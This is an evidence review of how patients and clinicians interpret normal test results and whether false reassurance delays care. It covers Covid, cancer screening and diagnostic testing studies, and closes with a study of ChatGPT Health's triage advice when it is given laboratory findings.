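Of the 285 people who chose a wrong statement, 272 chose "I am not infectious with coronavirus". The sentence about the remaining chance therefore prevented most of the false reassurance. People who read it did not rate the test as significantly less accurate and were just as willing to take one in future.

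The infographic showed the risk remaining after a negative result as a number of people. That risk was about 0.5%, because the infographic used the same accuracy and 1% starting risk as the imaginary test described earlier. The gain from 89% to 91% was small and could be due to chance. People who saw the infographic thought the test was more accurate than the others did, even though the infographic showed that the test misses half of all infections.

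The percentages in the table probably overstate people's understanding. The correct statement almost repeats the official wording, so a reader could choose it by matching the words. It would also be correct whether the remaining risk was 0.5% or 18%, so we can't tell from the experiment whether anyone had a sense of how large the risk was. Misunderstanding was more common among people with less education or weaker numeracy. It was also more common among Black participants and those of mixed ethnicity than among White British participants.

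Clearer messages did not change whether people intended to keep taking precautions, such as washing their hands and avoiding other people. On a seven-point scale, they rated their likelihood of doing so at 6.4 on average, and this hardly varied between the messages. Even those who thought they could not be infectious planned to be as careful as everyone else. But England was in lockdown at the time, and the average was so close to the maximum that clearer messages could hardly have raised it. These findings therefore do not show that misunderstanding a result is harmless, particularly for patients deciding whether to see a doctor.

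### Explanations that can be worse than none

An explanation can also make people more certain than they would have been without one. In *How do the UK public interpret COVID-19 test results?*, Recchia, Schneider and Freeman told 1,744 UK adults about John, who felt ill and had a 50% chance of having Covid based on his symptoms. He took a PCR test, the more accurate laboratory test. Half the participants read that it was positive and half that it was negative. Some received no explanation. Others read one from an official website in the UK, the US or New Zealand, or a version of the UK text that the researchers had changed to make the uncertainty clearer.

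John's actual chance of having Covid after a negative result was about 24%. The participants guessed 38% on average, so on average they were not falsely reassured. Part of the overestimate may come from people who put the slider near 50%, as a quarter of all participants did. In surveys, an answer of 50% often means "I don't know".

The choice of explanation made no difference to the average guess, but it affected how many people were certain. Across positive and negative results, 20% of those who read the UK text said John's chance of having Covid was exactly 0% or 100%, compared with 12% of those who read no explanation and 6% of those who read the New Zealand text. When John had tested negative, 17% of those who read the UK text completely disagreed that he should isolate, compared with 11% with no explanation and 4% with the New Zealand text. The difference between 17% and 11% could be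 due to chance, and the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance.

The UK text described a negative result as meaning "the test did not find coronavirus". This wording is accurate, and it carefully describes the test rather than the patient. But the text did not mention that the test could be wrong, and its readers were more certain than people who had no explanation. The New Zealand text explained how often such tests are wrong, especially in everyday use. Its readers found it the hardest to understand and were less confident in their answers. These drawbacks may be acceptable when the true answer is uncertain.

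It is also hard to know what people mean when they say they have no risk. Waller, Rubin and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunity Passports' for SARS-CoV-2*, asked 1,204 UK adults to imagine a positive antibody test, which suggests a past infection and some protection against another. This differs from a normal result, but it raises a similar problem of overconfidence. Among participants who read about an "immunity" test, 19% thought they had no risk of catching Covid in future, compared with 10% of those who read about an "antibody" test. Yet when participants marked their risk on a scale from 0 to 100, half of those who had chosen "no risk" put it at 12.5% or higher. Some of them may have meant that the risk was too small to worry about.

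Asking people what they would do avoids some of this ambiguity. Woloshin, Dewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing How Consumers Interpret and Act on Results*, asked 338 US adults to imagine being Jamie, who takes a Covid test at home. In three scenarios, Jamie had symptoms, recent contact with an infected person, or both, so official advice was to quarantine even after a negative test. In the fourth, Jamie had neither and did not need to quarantine after a negative test. Participants received the instructions that US regulators had authorised, a version that the researchers had redesigned to compare the possible situations clearly, or no instructions.

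| Instructions | Would quarantine after a negative test, high starting risk | Would quarantine after a negative test, low starting risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 10% |
| Authorised | 67% | 31% |
| Redesigned | 86% | 22% |

People without instructions distinguished well between high and low risk. The share who would quarantine was 66 percentage points higher when Jamie's starting risk was high, compared with only 36 points higher among people given the authorised instructions. Those instructions seem to have made some people too relaxed and others too cautious. However, only the difference between 67% and 86% met the researchers' strict standard for ruling out chance, and each low-risk group had only about 30 people. The participants were paid online workers, and most had a college degree.

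### Remembering a number without using it

People who are told how accurate a test is may still not apply that information to themselves. In *Communicating the Imperfect Diagnostic Accuracy of COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-Tests*, Li, Kalra and colleagues (2024) divided 226 Australian adults into three groups. One group saw the manufacturer's figures for a home test, including a sensitivity of 97.1%. Another saw the 52% sensitivity found in an independent study of people testing themselves, presented in plain language and with rows of small icons representing people. A control group saw no accuracy figures.

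The plain version helped people understand what the figures meant. Of those who saw it, 64% could work out how many infected people the test would detect, compared with 50% of those who saw the manufacturer's leaflet. In the same two groups, 57% and 24% could work out how many uninfected people would test negative. Most people in both groups could recall the sensitivity they had read.

All three groups then imagined situations in which they might have Covid. In one, they had a sore throat and a runny nose after a dinner party where three people turned out to be infected, but their own test was negative. The researchers estimated the remaining risk of infection at 25%. In this situation, 63% of the people who had seen the plain version said they would stay at home, compared with 59% of those with the manufacturer's leaflet and 49% of the control group. With only about 75 people in each group,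 these differences could be due to chance.

More surprisingly, people who had read that the test finds 52% of infections gave similar estimates of their own chance of being infected to people who had read that it finds 97.1%. A negative result is much weaker evidence at the lower sensitivity. For someone with a 50% chance of infection beforehand, it would leave a risk of about 33%, compared with about 3% at the higher sensitivity. (The researchers' figure of 25% seems to be a rounded reading from a chart.) The participants apparently did not apply what they had learned about the test to their own case.

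### Base-rate neglect

Base-rate neglect means judging what a piece of evidence shows without considering how likely the conclusion was beforehand. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) demonstrated it in a non-medical task. They told participants that a short personality sketch had been drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants heard that 70 were engineers, and others that 30 were. Both sets of participants gave nearly the same chance that the sketch described an engineer, because they judged by how well it fitted their idea of one.

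Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard how likely it is that someone with a positive test result has a disease, if one person in 1,000 has the disease and the test wrongly flags 5% of people without it. The answer is about 2%, because out of 1,000 people, the test would flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are not. Only 11 of the 60 got this right, and the most common answer was 95%.

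After an abnormal result, this mistake makes a rare disease seem far too likely. After a normal result, it can make people overestimate or underestimate their risk, depending on which number they mistake for it. Suppose a man reads that the stool test FIT misses 9% of bowel cancers, and takes this to mean that he has a 9% chance of cancer after a normal result. If his risk was 1% before the test, it is now about 0.1%, so his estimate is about 90 times too high. His estimate would be too low only if he had been more likely than not to have cancer before the test.

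People can underestimate their risk if they apply the same negative predictive value to everyone. In Liverpool's trial of rapid Covid tests, that value was 99.2%. If someone with a fever and an infected partner relied on it after testing negative, they would put their risk of infection at 0.8% instead of about 18%. This error reassures the people with the most reason to be concerned, and statements such as "99% of negative results are correct" can lead people to make it.

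But people do not always neglect base rates. In Woloshin and colleagues' study of home tests, participants without instructions were much more likely to quarantine when Jamie had symptoms or had been near an infected person. They could see those facts in the scenario and knew from experience that they matter. A statistic about how common a disease is may be easier to ignore.

Presenting the information as counts of people, called natural frequencies, reduces the error. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, 50 had the disease but got a normal result. That number already reflects how rare the disease is, so readers only have to compare it with the total number of normal results. When the information is given as percentages, readers have to combine them, and many don't know how.

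Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave students a set of such problems in both forms. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. When the same researchers tested 48 doctors in 1998, the doctors did so in 10% and 46% of cases. In a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017), 4% of answers were correct with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies help a great deal, but most people still get the answer wrong. Most of these problems ask about a positive result, so they are weaker evidence about how people understand a normal one.

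In the smear and lateral flow experiments, adding numbers or an infographic brought little or no benefit. But those experiments only measured whether people knew that some risk remained, which a sentence can convey. To decide whether to see a doctor this week, a person also needs to know roughly how large the risk is. Counts might help more with that, but none of the experiments on normal results tested it properly.

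### Clinicians overestimate the risk too

Clinicians also misjudge normal results, but they tend to overestimate the remaining risk. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care to estimate the chance of disease in four cases, before the test and then after a positive and a negative result. The table compares the practitioners' median estimates after a negative result with ranges that an expert panel drew from published research.

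| Disease and test | Estimate before the test | Evidence | Estimate after a normal result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% | 25–42% | 50% | 10–19% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | below 0.05% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, exercise test | 10% | 1–4.4% | 5% | 0.4–2.5% |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% | 0–1% | 5% | 0–0.1% |

Most of the error came from clinicians' estimates of risk before the test. The researchers compared each clinician's estimates before and after the result to work out the likelihood ratio the clinician had implicitly used. For a normal chest X-ray, exercise test or urine culture, the typical clinician lowered the odds by about the right factor, but started from a risk that was much too high. After a normal mammogram, however, the typical clinician did not lower the odds of breast cancer at all, though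 the result should cut them to between a twentieth and a quarter of what they were.

Morgan and colleagues also asked a version of the Harvard question, in which a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The median estimate of the chance of disease after a positive result was again 95%, when the correct answer is 2%. After a negative result, the median estimate was 5%, when the correct answer is zero, because a test with a sensitivity of 100% never misses a case. Many clinicians had probably subtracted the 95% specificity from 100%, although specificity doesn't measure how many cases a test misses.

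These overestimates affected what clinicians said they would do. After a clear chest X-ray, 73% said they would still prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia. More than half of the participants were still in training, but qualified doctors overestimated the risk too. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that such overestimates can also lead to missed diagnoses. A doctor who wrongly attributes a symptom to one disease may stop looking for the real cause.

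After a normal result, a patient can therefore believe the risk is zero while the doctor overestimates it. They may correct each other if they talk, but the 61-year-old man with the normal blood panel lost that chance when he cancelled his appointment.

### When the explanation is a conversation with an AI

All of these experiments used fixed texts, most of them short and each about a single disease. A sentence that works in a three-sentence message may not work as well near the end of a page about thirty blood values. A blood panel also has no single disease whose likelihood the reader can estimate. A caveat such as "these tests cannot rule out every illness" does not tell the reader what to look out for, unlike "There is still a chance you may be infectious".

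Patients' own preferences may add to the problem. In *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a systematic review, patients wanted summaries that clearly said whether a value was in a healthy range. One participant asked for "a note that said normal/abnormal or something like that". An assistant can easily provide this, but the smear studies suggest that many people misread the word "normal" on its own. *Communicating blood test results in primary care*, another systematic review, found no randomised trials and no proven best way to communicate results. It also found that patients particularly wanted to know what would happen next, which they can't learn from the word "normal" alone.

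Unlike a leaflet, an assistant can ask about symptoms, age and history, and then explain what the result means for that person. Whether this helps depends on what the person tells it and what they do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written with doctors, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Some used one of three chatbots to decide what to do, and others used a source of their choice, such as a search engine.

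According to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*, people who used a chatbot identified the problem about a third of the time and chose the right course of action about 45% of the time, which was no better than the control group. Users often left out relevant information, and some misunderstood or ignored the advice they received. The scenarios described symptoms rather than test results, and today's assistants are more capable than the models in the study. Better models might ask for the missing information, but users could still misread the answer. An experiment on normal results would therefore have to test what people believe after the conversation as well as whether the assistant's reply was correct.

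The closest experiment so far used radiology reports. *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of 1,815 people recruited online in July 2025. For each of three imaging findings, participants read the original report and then an AI-generated summary, and answered questions after reading each text. The summaries improved comprehension, reduced anxiety, and made people more willing to wait for a scheduled follow-up appointment instead of calling their doctor.

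Everyone read the original report first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same information twice. The participants were also only imagining that the reports were theirs. Being willing to wait is good if the finding is harmless and the appointment is soon, but bad if the patient has a worsening symptom that the scan did not explain. Lower anxiety is just as ambiguous, because it could come from understanding the risk better or from believing there is none.

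No published experiment appears to have shown people an AI's explanation of a normal result and then measured how much risk they thought remained. The lateral flow study would be easy to adapt for this. Adding two sentences cut the share of wrong answers in that study from 46% to 11%, but nobody yet knows whether similar sentences would work as well within a longer conversation with an assistant.

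## Does a normal result make people put off care?

Researchers debated this question long before people could ask chatbots about their test results. In *Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?*, Cooper, Harvie and French (2017) reached the most sceptical conclusion, that false reassurance "should not be considered a significant harm of screening". They found nine trials that compared people who had received a negative screening result with people who had not had the screening. The trials included 55 measurements, taken from immediately after the screening to as much as 11 years later. The differences between the two groups were typically small, and few were statistically significant.

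### What the sceptical review measured

Cooper and colleagues counted four kinds of outcome as signs of false reassurance:

- how likely people thought they were to get the disease
- how anxious or worried they were
- whether they smoked, drank, exercised or ate healthily, or planned to change these habits
- how they rated their own health

The concern behind the review was that people would treat a negative result as a "certificate of health" and see less reason to give up smoking or lose weight. Delay in seeing a doctor was not on the list, but someone could keep all their healthy habits and still ignore blood in their stool for six months because a screening test had been clear.

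Trials with a comparison group can show cause and effect, which most research on this subject cannot. But Cooper and colleagues found a high risk of bias in these trials, and the measures of behaviour were often not valid. Changes in perceived risk are also hard to interpret, because a negative result ought to lower it. A small average change could hide a minority who think their risk is zero, as almost a quarter of the women in Sheffield did after a normal smear.

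One Dutch study did measure delay. In *Breast cancer screening* (2008), de Gelder, van As and colleagues asked 155 breast cancer patients at a Rotterdam clinic about their screening history and any breast changes they had noticed. Of the 32 who had been screened before noticing symptoms, 31.2% had waited at least 30 days to see a GP, compared with 31.0% of the 42 with symptoms who had never been screened. The researchers concluded that false reassurance played a minor role at most.

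This is the right comparison, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points. Women who accept screening invitations may also be quicker to see a doctor in general, which would partly hide any delay the screening caused.

### When the test misses the disease

A false negative delays diagnosis even if it doesn't reassure the patient, because a correct result would have led to treatment sooner. Reassurance adds to the delay only if the patient waits longer to report a symptom than they would have without the test. To show this, researchers have to compare people who had a normal result with similar people who had no test.

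Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues (2000), in *False-negative results in screening programmes*, found very little research on the consequences of false negatives. They screened 6,660 abstracts for the British health service and identified 420 papers that might be relevant, but most of the studies offered only anecdotes. Thirteen papers had figures on the medical consequences of false negatives. Eight studies covered the psychological consequences of negative results, but only one directly studied people who had received a false negative. That study, on screening in pregnancy, measured how parents felt about the affected child and whom they blamed, so it didn't show whether a normal result makes people put off care.

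In the journal version of the review, Petticrew and colleagues described evidence of false reassurance as "hard to find". The breast cancer studies had mixed results. In one, women with a lump that a doctor could feel were more likely to have cancer in their lymph nodes if a negative mammogram had delayed their biopsy. A British study found that a false negative made no difference to prognosis. In a Canadian screening trial, screening errors delayed diagnosis by one to 11 months in 35% of the cancers found between screening rounds.

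None of this shows that reassurance made anyone wait. Most of the studies were small and looked back at old mammograms, and a misread mammogram delays diagnosis even if the woman reports her symptoms promptly. Petticrew and colleagues also warned that the lack of consistent proof that false negatives lead to more advanced cancer might be "absence of evidence rather than evidence of absence".

Both reviews found little good evidence, so they are closer than their conclusions suggest. Petticrew and colleagues took this as a reason to follow people with false negatives over time. Cooper and colleagues, who had trials of other outcomes to draw on, thought the harm was probably small and further research was worth doing if it was cheap.

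### What patients say about waiting

The evidence is more concerning for people who already have symptoms. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* excluded screening and reviewed 19 studies of people who had seen a doctor about a symptom and not been diagnosed with cancer. In one of these studies, 155 people with head and neck cancer had initially been given an all-clear. Half waited more than three weeks before going back, and a tenth waited more than four months. In a survey of 3,005 Australian women with breast symptoms, the most common reason for not seeing a doctor about a lump was having already seen one about it. One bowel cancer patient kept seeing blood on the toilet paper after a colonoscopy had found nothing, but recalled, "so I did nothing for about two years".

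Among 242 American patients with bowel cancer, those first told they had something else took 10.2 months to get the right diagnosis, compared with 2.4 months for the others. But doctors may have been more likely to misdiagnose patients with vague symptoms, whose cancers would have taken longer to find anyway. The 10.2 months also include any time doctors spent pursuing the wrong diagnosis. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the delay, if any, came from patients feeling reassured.

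Fourteen of the 19 studies relied on interviews, mostly with people who already knew they had cancer. Someone just diagnosed with cancer may find it easier to say "the doctor told me it was nothing" than "I ignored it", and the review acknowledges that such answers may mask guilt. Interviews with cancer patients also leave out everyone who waited after an all-clear and turned out to be well.

Barnett, Weller and colleagues (2018), in *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal*, looked more closely at how a result might affect the decision to see a doctor. They interviewed 26 people in Scotland and England who were diagnosed with bowel cancer within about two years of a negative screening test. The test was an older, less sensitive relative of FIT. In pilots of the British screening programmes, 30% to 50% of bowel cancers in the screened population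 were diagnosed between rounds of this test.

The people Barnett and colleagues interviewed had taken their normal result as an all-clear, but most did not think about it when their symptoms began. They were tired, had a sore hip, or assumed that their bleeding came from piles, so neither cancer nor the test occurred to them. Most said they had seen their GP within days or weeks.

A smaller group did consider cancer, but remembered the result and waited. One man knew that the screening programme told people with symptoms to see their GP, but he said he let the clear result be "another excuse not to go". Another man followed similar advice in the leaflet and went to his GP promptly after some bleeding.

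These interviews had no comparison group, so they can't show that the negative result caused a delay. Even the people who mentioned the result often had other reasons for waiting, such as a family holiday or a spouse who needed care. But the interviews suggest why the average effect of screening might be small. A negative result can only delay care for people who suspect the disease and remember the test. Without the test, those people might have been among the first to see a doctor.

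### Diagnosis takes longer after a normal test

More recent studies have used medical records to measure the time from test to diagnosis in much larger groups. Everyone in the table below had cancer and a recorded result from the test.

| Test and cancer | Patients with cancer | Median time to diagnosis after a normal result | Median time after an abnormal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, lung cancer, Leeds | 2,129 | 204 days | 43 days |
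| CA125, ovarian cancer, England | 456 | 64 days | 35 days |
| FIT, bowel cancer, Glasgow | 1,294 | 176 days | 29 days (highest results only) |

The Glasgow figures come from *Faecal haemoglobin-based referral and investigation prioritisation is associated with colorectal cancer-specific survival* (McSorley, Burton and colleagues, 2026). The ovarian cancer figures come from *CA125 test result, test-to-diagnosis interval, and stage in ovarian cancer at diagnosis* (Funston, Mounce and colleagues, 2021).

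The gaps in time to diagnosis are large, but they do not measure how long patients put off care. An abnormal result speeds up diagnosis because it triggers a referral, so some gap would appear even if a normal result changed no one's behaviour. The interval from test to diagnosis also includes time the patient waits at home, time the GP spends trying another treatment and time in a hospital queue.

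In Glasgow, part of the wait after a normal FIT was health service policy. Doctors could refer these patients less urgently or look after them in general practice, and 65% had no recorded referral to a bowel specialist. Those who did have a colonoscopy or similar examination waited a median of 218 days, compared with 28 days for patients with the highest results. This policy makes sense for most people, since only 163 of the 88,005 patients with a normal FIT were diagnosed with bowel cancer within three years.

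The Glasgow study may also have missed some delays. If a patient had taken more than one FIT, McSorley and colleagues used the highest result and counted the days from that test. A patient who had a normal result, didn't go back to a doctor for a year and then had an abnormal result would therefore appear in the data as someone diagnosed soon after an abnormal result.

Högberg, Karling and colleagues (2013), in *Immunochemical faecal occult blood tests in primary care*, avoided this problem by classifying patients by their first set of tests. They examined the records of all 323 people in one Swedish county who first went to primary care and were later found to have bowel cancer or a growth likely to become one. Of those with a negative stool test, 64% were diagnosed through an emergency admission, compared with 23% of those with a positive test and 26% of those with no test.

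The difference between 64% and 26% is the closest these record studies come to showing that a normal result is worse than no result. But only 25 people had a negative test. None of them had visible bleeding, whereas more than half of the untested patients did, and visible bleeding usually leads a doctor to order an endoscopy straight away. Högberg and colleagues also thought the negative results had probably misled the doctors. Patients may have gone back as often as they should have and still waited months for a colonoscopy.

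A longer wait does not always mean a worse outcome. Funston and colleagues found that, among women diagnosed with ovarian cancer, 86% of those with a normal CA125 had early-stage disease, compared with 35% of those with an abnormal result. About half of the women with a normal result had slow-growing borderline tumours, but the difference remained large without them. Aggressive cancers tend to raise CA125 and cause obvious symptoms, so doctors find them quickly, but they are already advanced by then.

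The same pattern complicates the results from Leeds. Lung cancer patients with a negative X-ray were no more likely than the others to have advanced disease at diagnosis. But among patients diagnosed more than six weeks after the X-ray, 64% of those with a negative result had advanced cancer, compared with 55% of those with a positive one, according to *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes*. This gap is weak evidence that delay did harm, because the comparison leaves out everyone diagnosed within six weeks. Most of them had a positive X-ray and advanced cancer, so leaving them out makes the positive group look healthier.

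In Leeds, only 98 of the 376 patients with a negative X-ray had another one through their GP before their diagnosis. The second X-ray was positive in 68 of those cases. The records don't show whether the other patients hadn't gone back to their GP or whether their doctors had chosen a different test.

### Normal results often fail to reassure

Many doctors have patients who feel too little reassured by a normal result, rather than too much. *Reassurance after diagnostic testing with a low pretest probability of serious disease* (Rolfe and Burton, 2013) combined 14 randomised trials with 3,828 patients. The patients had symptoms such as indigestion, and the trials assigned them to have a diagnostic test or not. Their chance of serious disease was between 0.5% and 3%, according to *Diagnostic Testing in Low Pretest Probability Patients for Patient Reassurance* on TheNNT, a site that summarises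 medical evidence.

Testing had no clear effect on patients' worry about illness (three trials), their general anxiety (two trials) or whether their symptoms persisted (ten trials). The odds of worrying about illness were 13% lower after a test, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 45% lower to 39% higher.

Petrie and Sherriff offer some reasons for this in *Normal diagnostic test results do not reassure patients*. Patients may already have formed a frightening idea of what is wrong before the test, and they may take a normal result to mean that "the doctor hasn't found what is wrong yet". Hearing that nothing serious is wrong also leaves the symptom unexplained. In the interview study *‘How Does Nothing Show Up When I'm in So Much Agony?’*, some patients with unexplained abdominal pain were relieved by their normal tests. Another was still unsure and said, "maybe it isn't my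 gallbladder, but I don't know".

Testing did seem to make people less likely to go back to the doctor. Eleven of the trials counted later visits to primary care, and their results varied widely. After leaving out the outliers, Rolfe and Burton found that the odds of a later visit were 23% lower among patients who had been tested. Doctors would have to test 16 to 26 patients to prevent one visit, depending on the symptom, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In many patients, diagnostic testing isn’t reassuring after all* (2013).

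Patients were randomly assigned to have a test or not, so this is the best evidence that testing people with symptoms makes some of them less likely to return. It does not show that any of them should have returned. Most of these patients had nothing seriously wrong, so they benefit from making one fewer visit.

The trials were also far too small to detect harm. At a risk of 0.5% to 3%, about 20 to 115 of the 3,828 patients would have had a serious disease. If half of those patients had a test and it missed one case in five, two to 11 people across all 14 trials would have had a false negative. Even if none of them had seen a doctor for a year, the average number of visits would hardly have changed.

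Normal results can fail to reassure most patients and still delay care for a few. Rolfe and Burton measured the average effect on people at low risk, while the interviews with cancer patients describe the small number for whom waiting mattered most. Eight of the 14 trials were about indigestion, so they may be a poor guide to how people react to a clear mammogram or chest X-ray.

People can also put off care without feeling reassured. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’* found that some patients delayed because a doctor had dismissed their symptoms and they were afraid of looking like hypochondriacs. Others did not know what to do next. American bowel cancer patients in that review who had not heard what to do next took 8.2 months to get a diagnosis, compared with 3.4 months for the rest. A woman who is still worried after a normal result but thinks her doctor won't take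 her seriously would count as "not reassured" in a trial, and could still put off her next visit. Measuring worry is therefore a poor way to find out who will delay.

### Had anyone looked for harm from self-tests?

People who test themselves at home often have no clinician to explain a normal result, so they are the closest pre-AI comparison for people who read their results alone. *A Review of the Evidence of Harm from Self-Tests* (Brown, Djimeu and Cameron, 2014) covered 311 articles on home tests for HIV, other sexually transmitted infections and pregnancy, and on self-examination of the breasts and testicles. It found no documented case of harm from a false negative result and no evidence that a false negative had delayed treatment.

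This is less reassuring because the researchers weren't looking for such harm. To detect it, they would have had to follow people with negative results long enough to learn who had the disease after all, and then find out when those people sought care. Brown and colleagues report that the literature mostly mentions false negatives as a possibility or when discussing a test's accuracy. Fewer than a third of the 49 articles on HIV self-tests mentioned them at all. More than 130 of the 311 articles were about self-examination, which doesn't give people a result they could show to anyone.

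The review therefore shows that nobody had reported this harm, which is weak evidence that it was rare. Brown and colleagues advised against using feared harms as a reason to restrict HIV self-tests, but asked researchers to monitor for harm as more people used the tests. That seems a reasonable balance for someone who would otherwise not test at all.

In a more recent interview study, *Acceptability of at-home urine self-testing for bladder health problems*, most people with a normal result were pleased. A 70-year-old man said, "Carry on with your life basically." But two people were surprised because they had previously had blood in their urine. Bleeding from a bladder tumour can come and go, so they would need to know that a clear test did not explain the earlier bleeding. Asking people how they feel about a normal result cannot show whether they later get such bleeding checked, so monitoring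 would need to cover that too.

### Healthy people and people with symptoms

The evidence of delay is stronger for people who had symptoms when tested than for healthy people who were screened. The only direct comparison in healthy people, from Rotterdam, found no difference, and most of the bowel cancer patients Barnett and colleagues interviewed had not thought about their screening result when they became ill.

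Delay after screening is also hard to detect because so few people can be harmed by it. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports on a British trial of a blood test for many kinds of cancer in people aged 50 to 77. In the first round, 69,603 people had a negative result, and 708 of them (about 1%) turned out to have cancer, even though the test looked for many cancers and missed most cases. Healthy people also have no symptoms to report when the result arrives, and they may have forgotten the test by the time one appears.

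A normal result bears directly on whether people with symptoms decide to see a doctor again. Rolfe and Burton's trials show that testing can reduce later visits in this group, and the Swedish records and the interviews with cancer patients suggest that some of the people who wait are seriously ill. No study has yet randomly assigned people to have a test or not and then counted the visits they needed but did not make. Many people are in this position. *Advice after urgent suspected cancer referral when cancer is not found*, by Evans, Watson and colleagues, reports that 93% of urgent referrals for suspected cancer in England end without a cancer diagnosis.

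Research on breast self-examination suggests that women may react to a benign result in opposite ways, depending on who found the problem. Women who had found a lump themselves tended to examine their breasts less often afterwards. When the health service had found the problem, women were more likely to examine themselves more often.

People who have had a clear examination are not always at lower risk than everyone else. *The durability of previous examinations for cancer* (Lykkegaard, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) followed 3.3 million Danish adults for a year. Women who had had a clear diagnostic mammogram one to two years earlier were 64% more likely to be diagnosed with breast cancer than women of the same age who had not had one in the past ten years. Doctors had usually ordered the mammogram for a reason, such as a lump or a suspicious screening result, and some of those reasons still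 applied after the result was clear. The mammogram itself had not raised the women's risk. Colonoscopy was an exception, as people with a clear result had about a 40% lower risk of bowel cancer for up to ten years, perhaps because doctors can remove growths before they turn into cancer.

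## What do AI systems say when shown normal results, and why might they reassure too much?

An assistant can wrongly treat a normal result as proof that nothing is wrong, or it can send a healthy person to a doctor unnecessarily. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found both errors in ChatGPT Health. They tested it in January 2026, days after its launch, by giving it the same patient cases with and without test results.

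### The same patients, with and without findings

The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history. The other added findings, which could include laboratory values, vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and what a doctor saw on examination. The team also varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played the symptoms down, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. These variations produced 16 combinations for each version, or 960 messages in total.

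The messages with laboratory values looked much like what people paste into an assistant. They listed each value with its unit and reference range, and included the phrase "just posted to my patient portal". ChatGPT Health had to explain the case in up to 150 words and choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had already chosen the correct level using clinical guidelines. For half of the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table covers the other half, for which they accepted only one.

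| Right advice | Correct replies without findings | Correct replies with findings |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4.7% | 65.6% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 89.1% | 96.9% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 67.5% | 86.2% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 53.1% | 43.8% |

Including findings made ChatGPT Health's advice more accurate at every level of urgency except the highest. The largest gain came in mild cases, such as a viral sore throat or harmless palpitations. Without findings, ChatGPT Health told almost all of these patients to see a doctor, but with findings it correctly told about two-thirds of them to stay at home. In emergencies, accuracy fell by nine percentage points, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

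### Normal values next to dangerous ones

The emergency figures combine two scenarios whose results moved in opposite directions. In one, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes was thirsty, urinating often and slightly nauseous. The diagnosis was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. It can be fatal without hospital treatment.

When ChatGPT Health saw only the symptoms and history, it sent this patient to the emergency department in all 16 runs. When it also saw the findings, it sent the patient there in 11 runs and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in the other five. Doctors call advising less urgent care than a case needs under-triage.

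The findings included the abnormal values that establish ketoacidosis (high glucose, high ketones and slightly acidic blood), along with normal potassium and normal creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Ramaswamy and colleagues published extracts from the five replies. In one, ChatGPT Health described the potassium and creatinine as "currently okay, which is reassuring". In another, it said the same of the patient's vital signs and ability to sip fluids. In one reply, ChatGPT Health named early or mild ketoacidosis as the most likely explanation but still did not send the patient to hospital.

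A normal potassium means that one dangerous complication is absent for now, but it isn't evidence for or against ketoacidosis, which the other values had already shown. ChatGPT Health read the numbers correctly but gave the normal ones too much weight.

The other patient was a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used an inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15 of 16 runs without findings and 13 of 16 with them, so the findings helped slightly, if at all. The replies again focused on what was normal. One reply called it "reassuring" that the patient could speak in full sentences and was not straining the neck muscles to breathe.

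This patient's carbon dioxide level also shows how a reference interval can mislead. It was 46 mmHg, barely above the usual upper limit of 45. But people having an asthma attack tend to breathe fast, which lowers their carbon dioxide, so a level near the normal range can mean that they are tiring. Together with this patient's low oxygen and weak breathing, the level of 46 pointed to impending respiratory failure.

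The five missed cases of ketoacidosis are weak evidence about normal results in general. All 16 runs described the same fictional patient with small changes, and the added findings included both normal and abnormal values. Testing whether the normal potassium and creatinine caused the misses would require rerunning the case with only those two values removed.

### The suicide-help banner

ChatGPT can show a banner below a reply, headed "Help is available", with a link to the American suicide and crisis line. In one of the original scenarios, a patient was having suicidal thoughts and had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 runs without laboratory values and in none of the 16 runs with normal ones. ChatGPT Health gave the same advice in both versions about how urgently to seek care.

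Normal blood values don't indicate whether someone is at risk of suicide, so this looked like an extreme case of false reassurance. A reviewer asked whether it would happen in other scenarios, and Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote five more, for a total of seven scenarios and 224 replies.

The pattern did not hold. In a scenario about suicidal thoughts after an antidepressant had failed, the banner appeared in all 16 runs with findings and in only seven of 16 without. In another scenario, it appeared twice with findings and never without. It never appeared in the remaining four, although the patients in two of them had a method in mind. The researchers found no consistent link between the banner and either the findings or the severity of the case. The banner's unreliability is a serious fault, but the results do not show that normal blood tests stop it from appearing.

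### What the 52% figure measures

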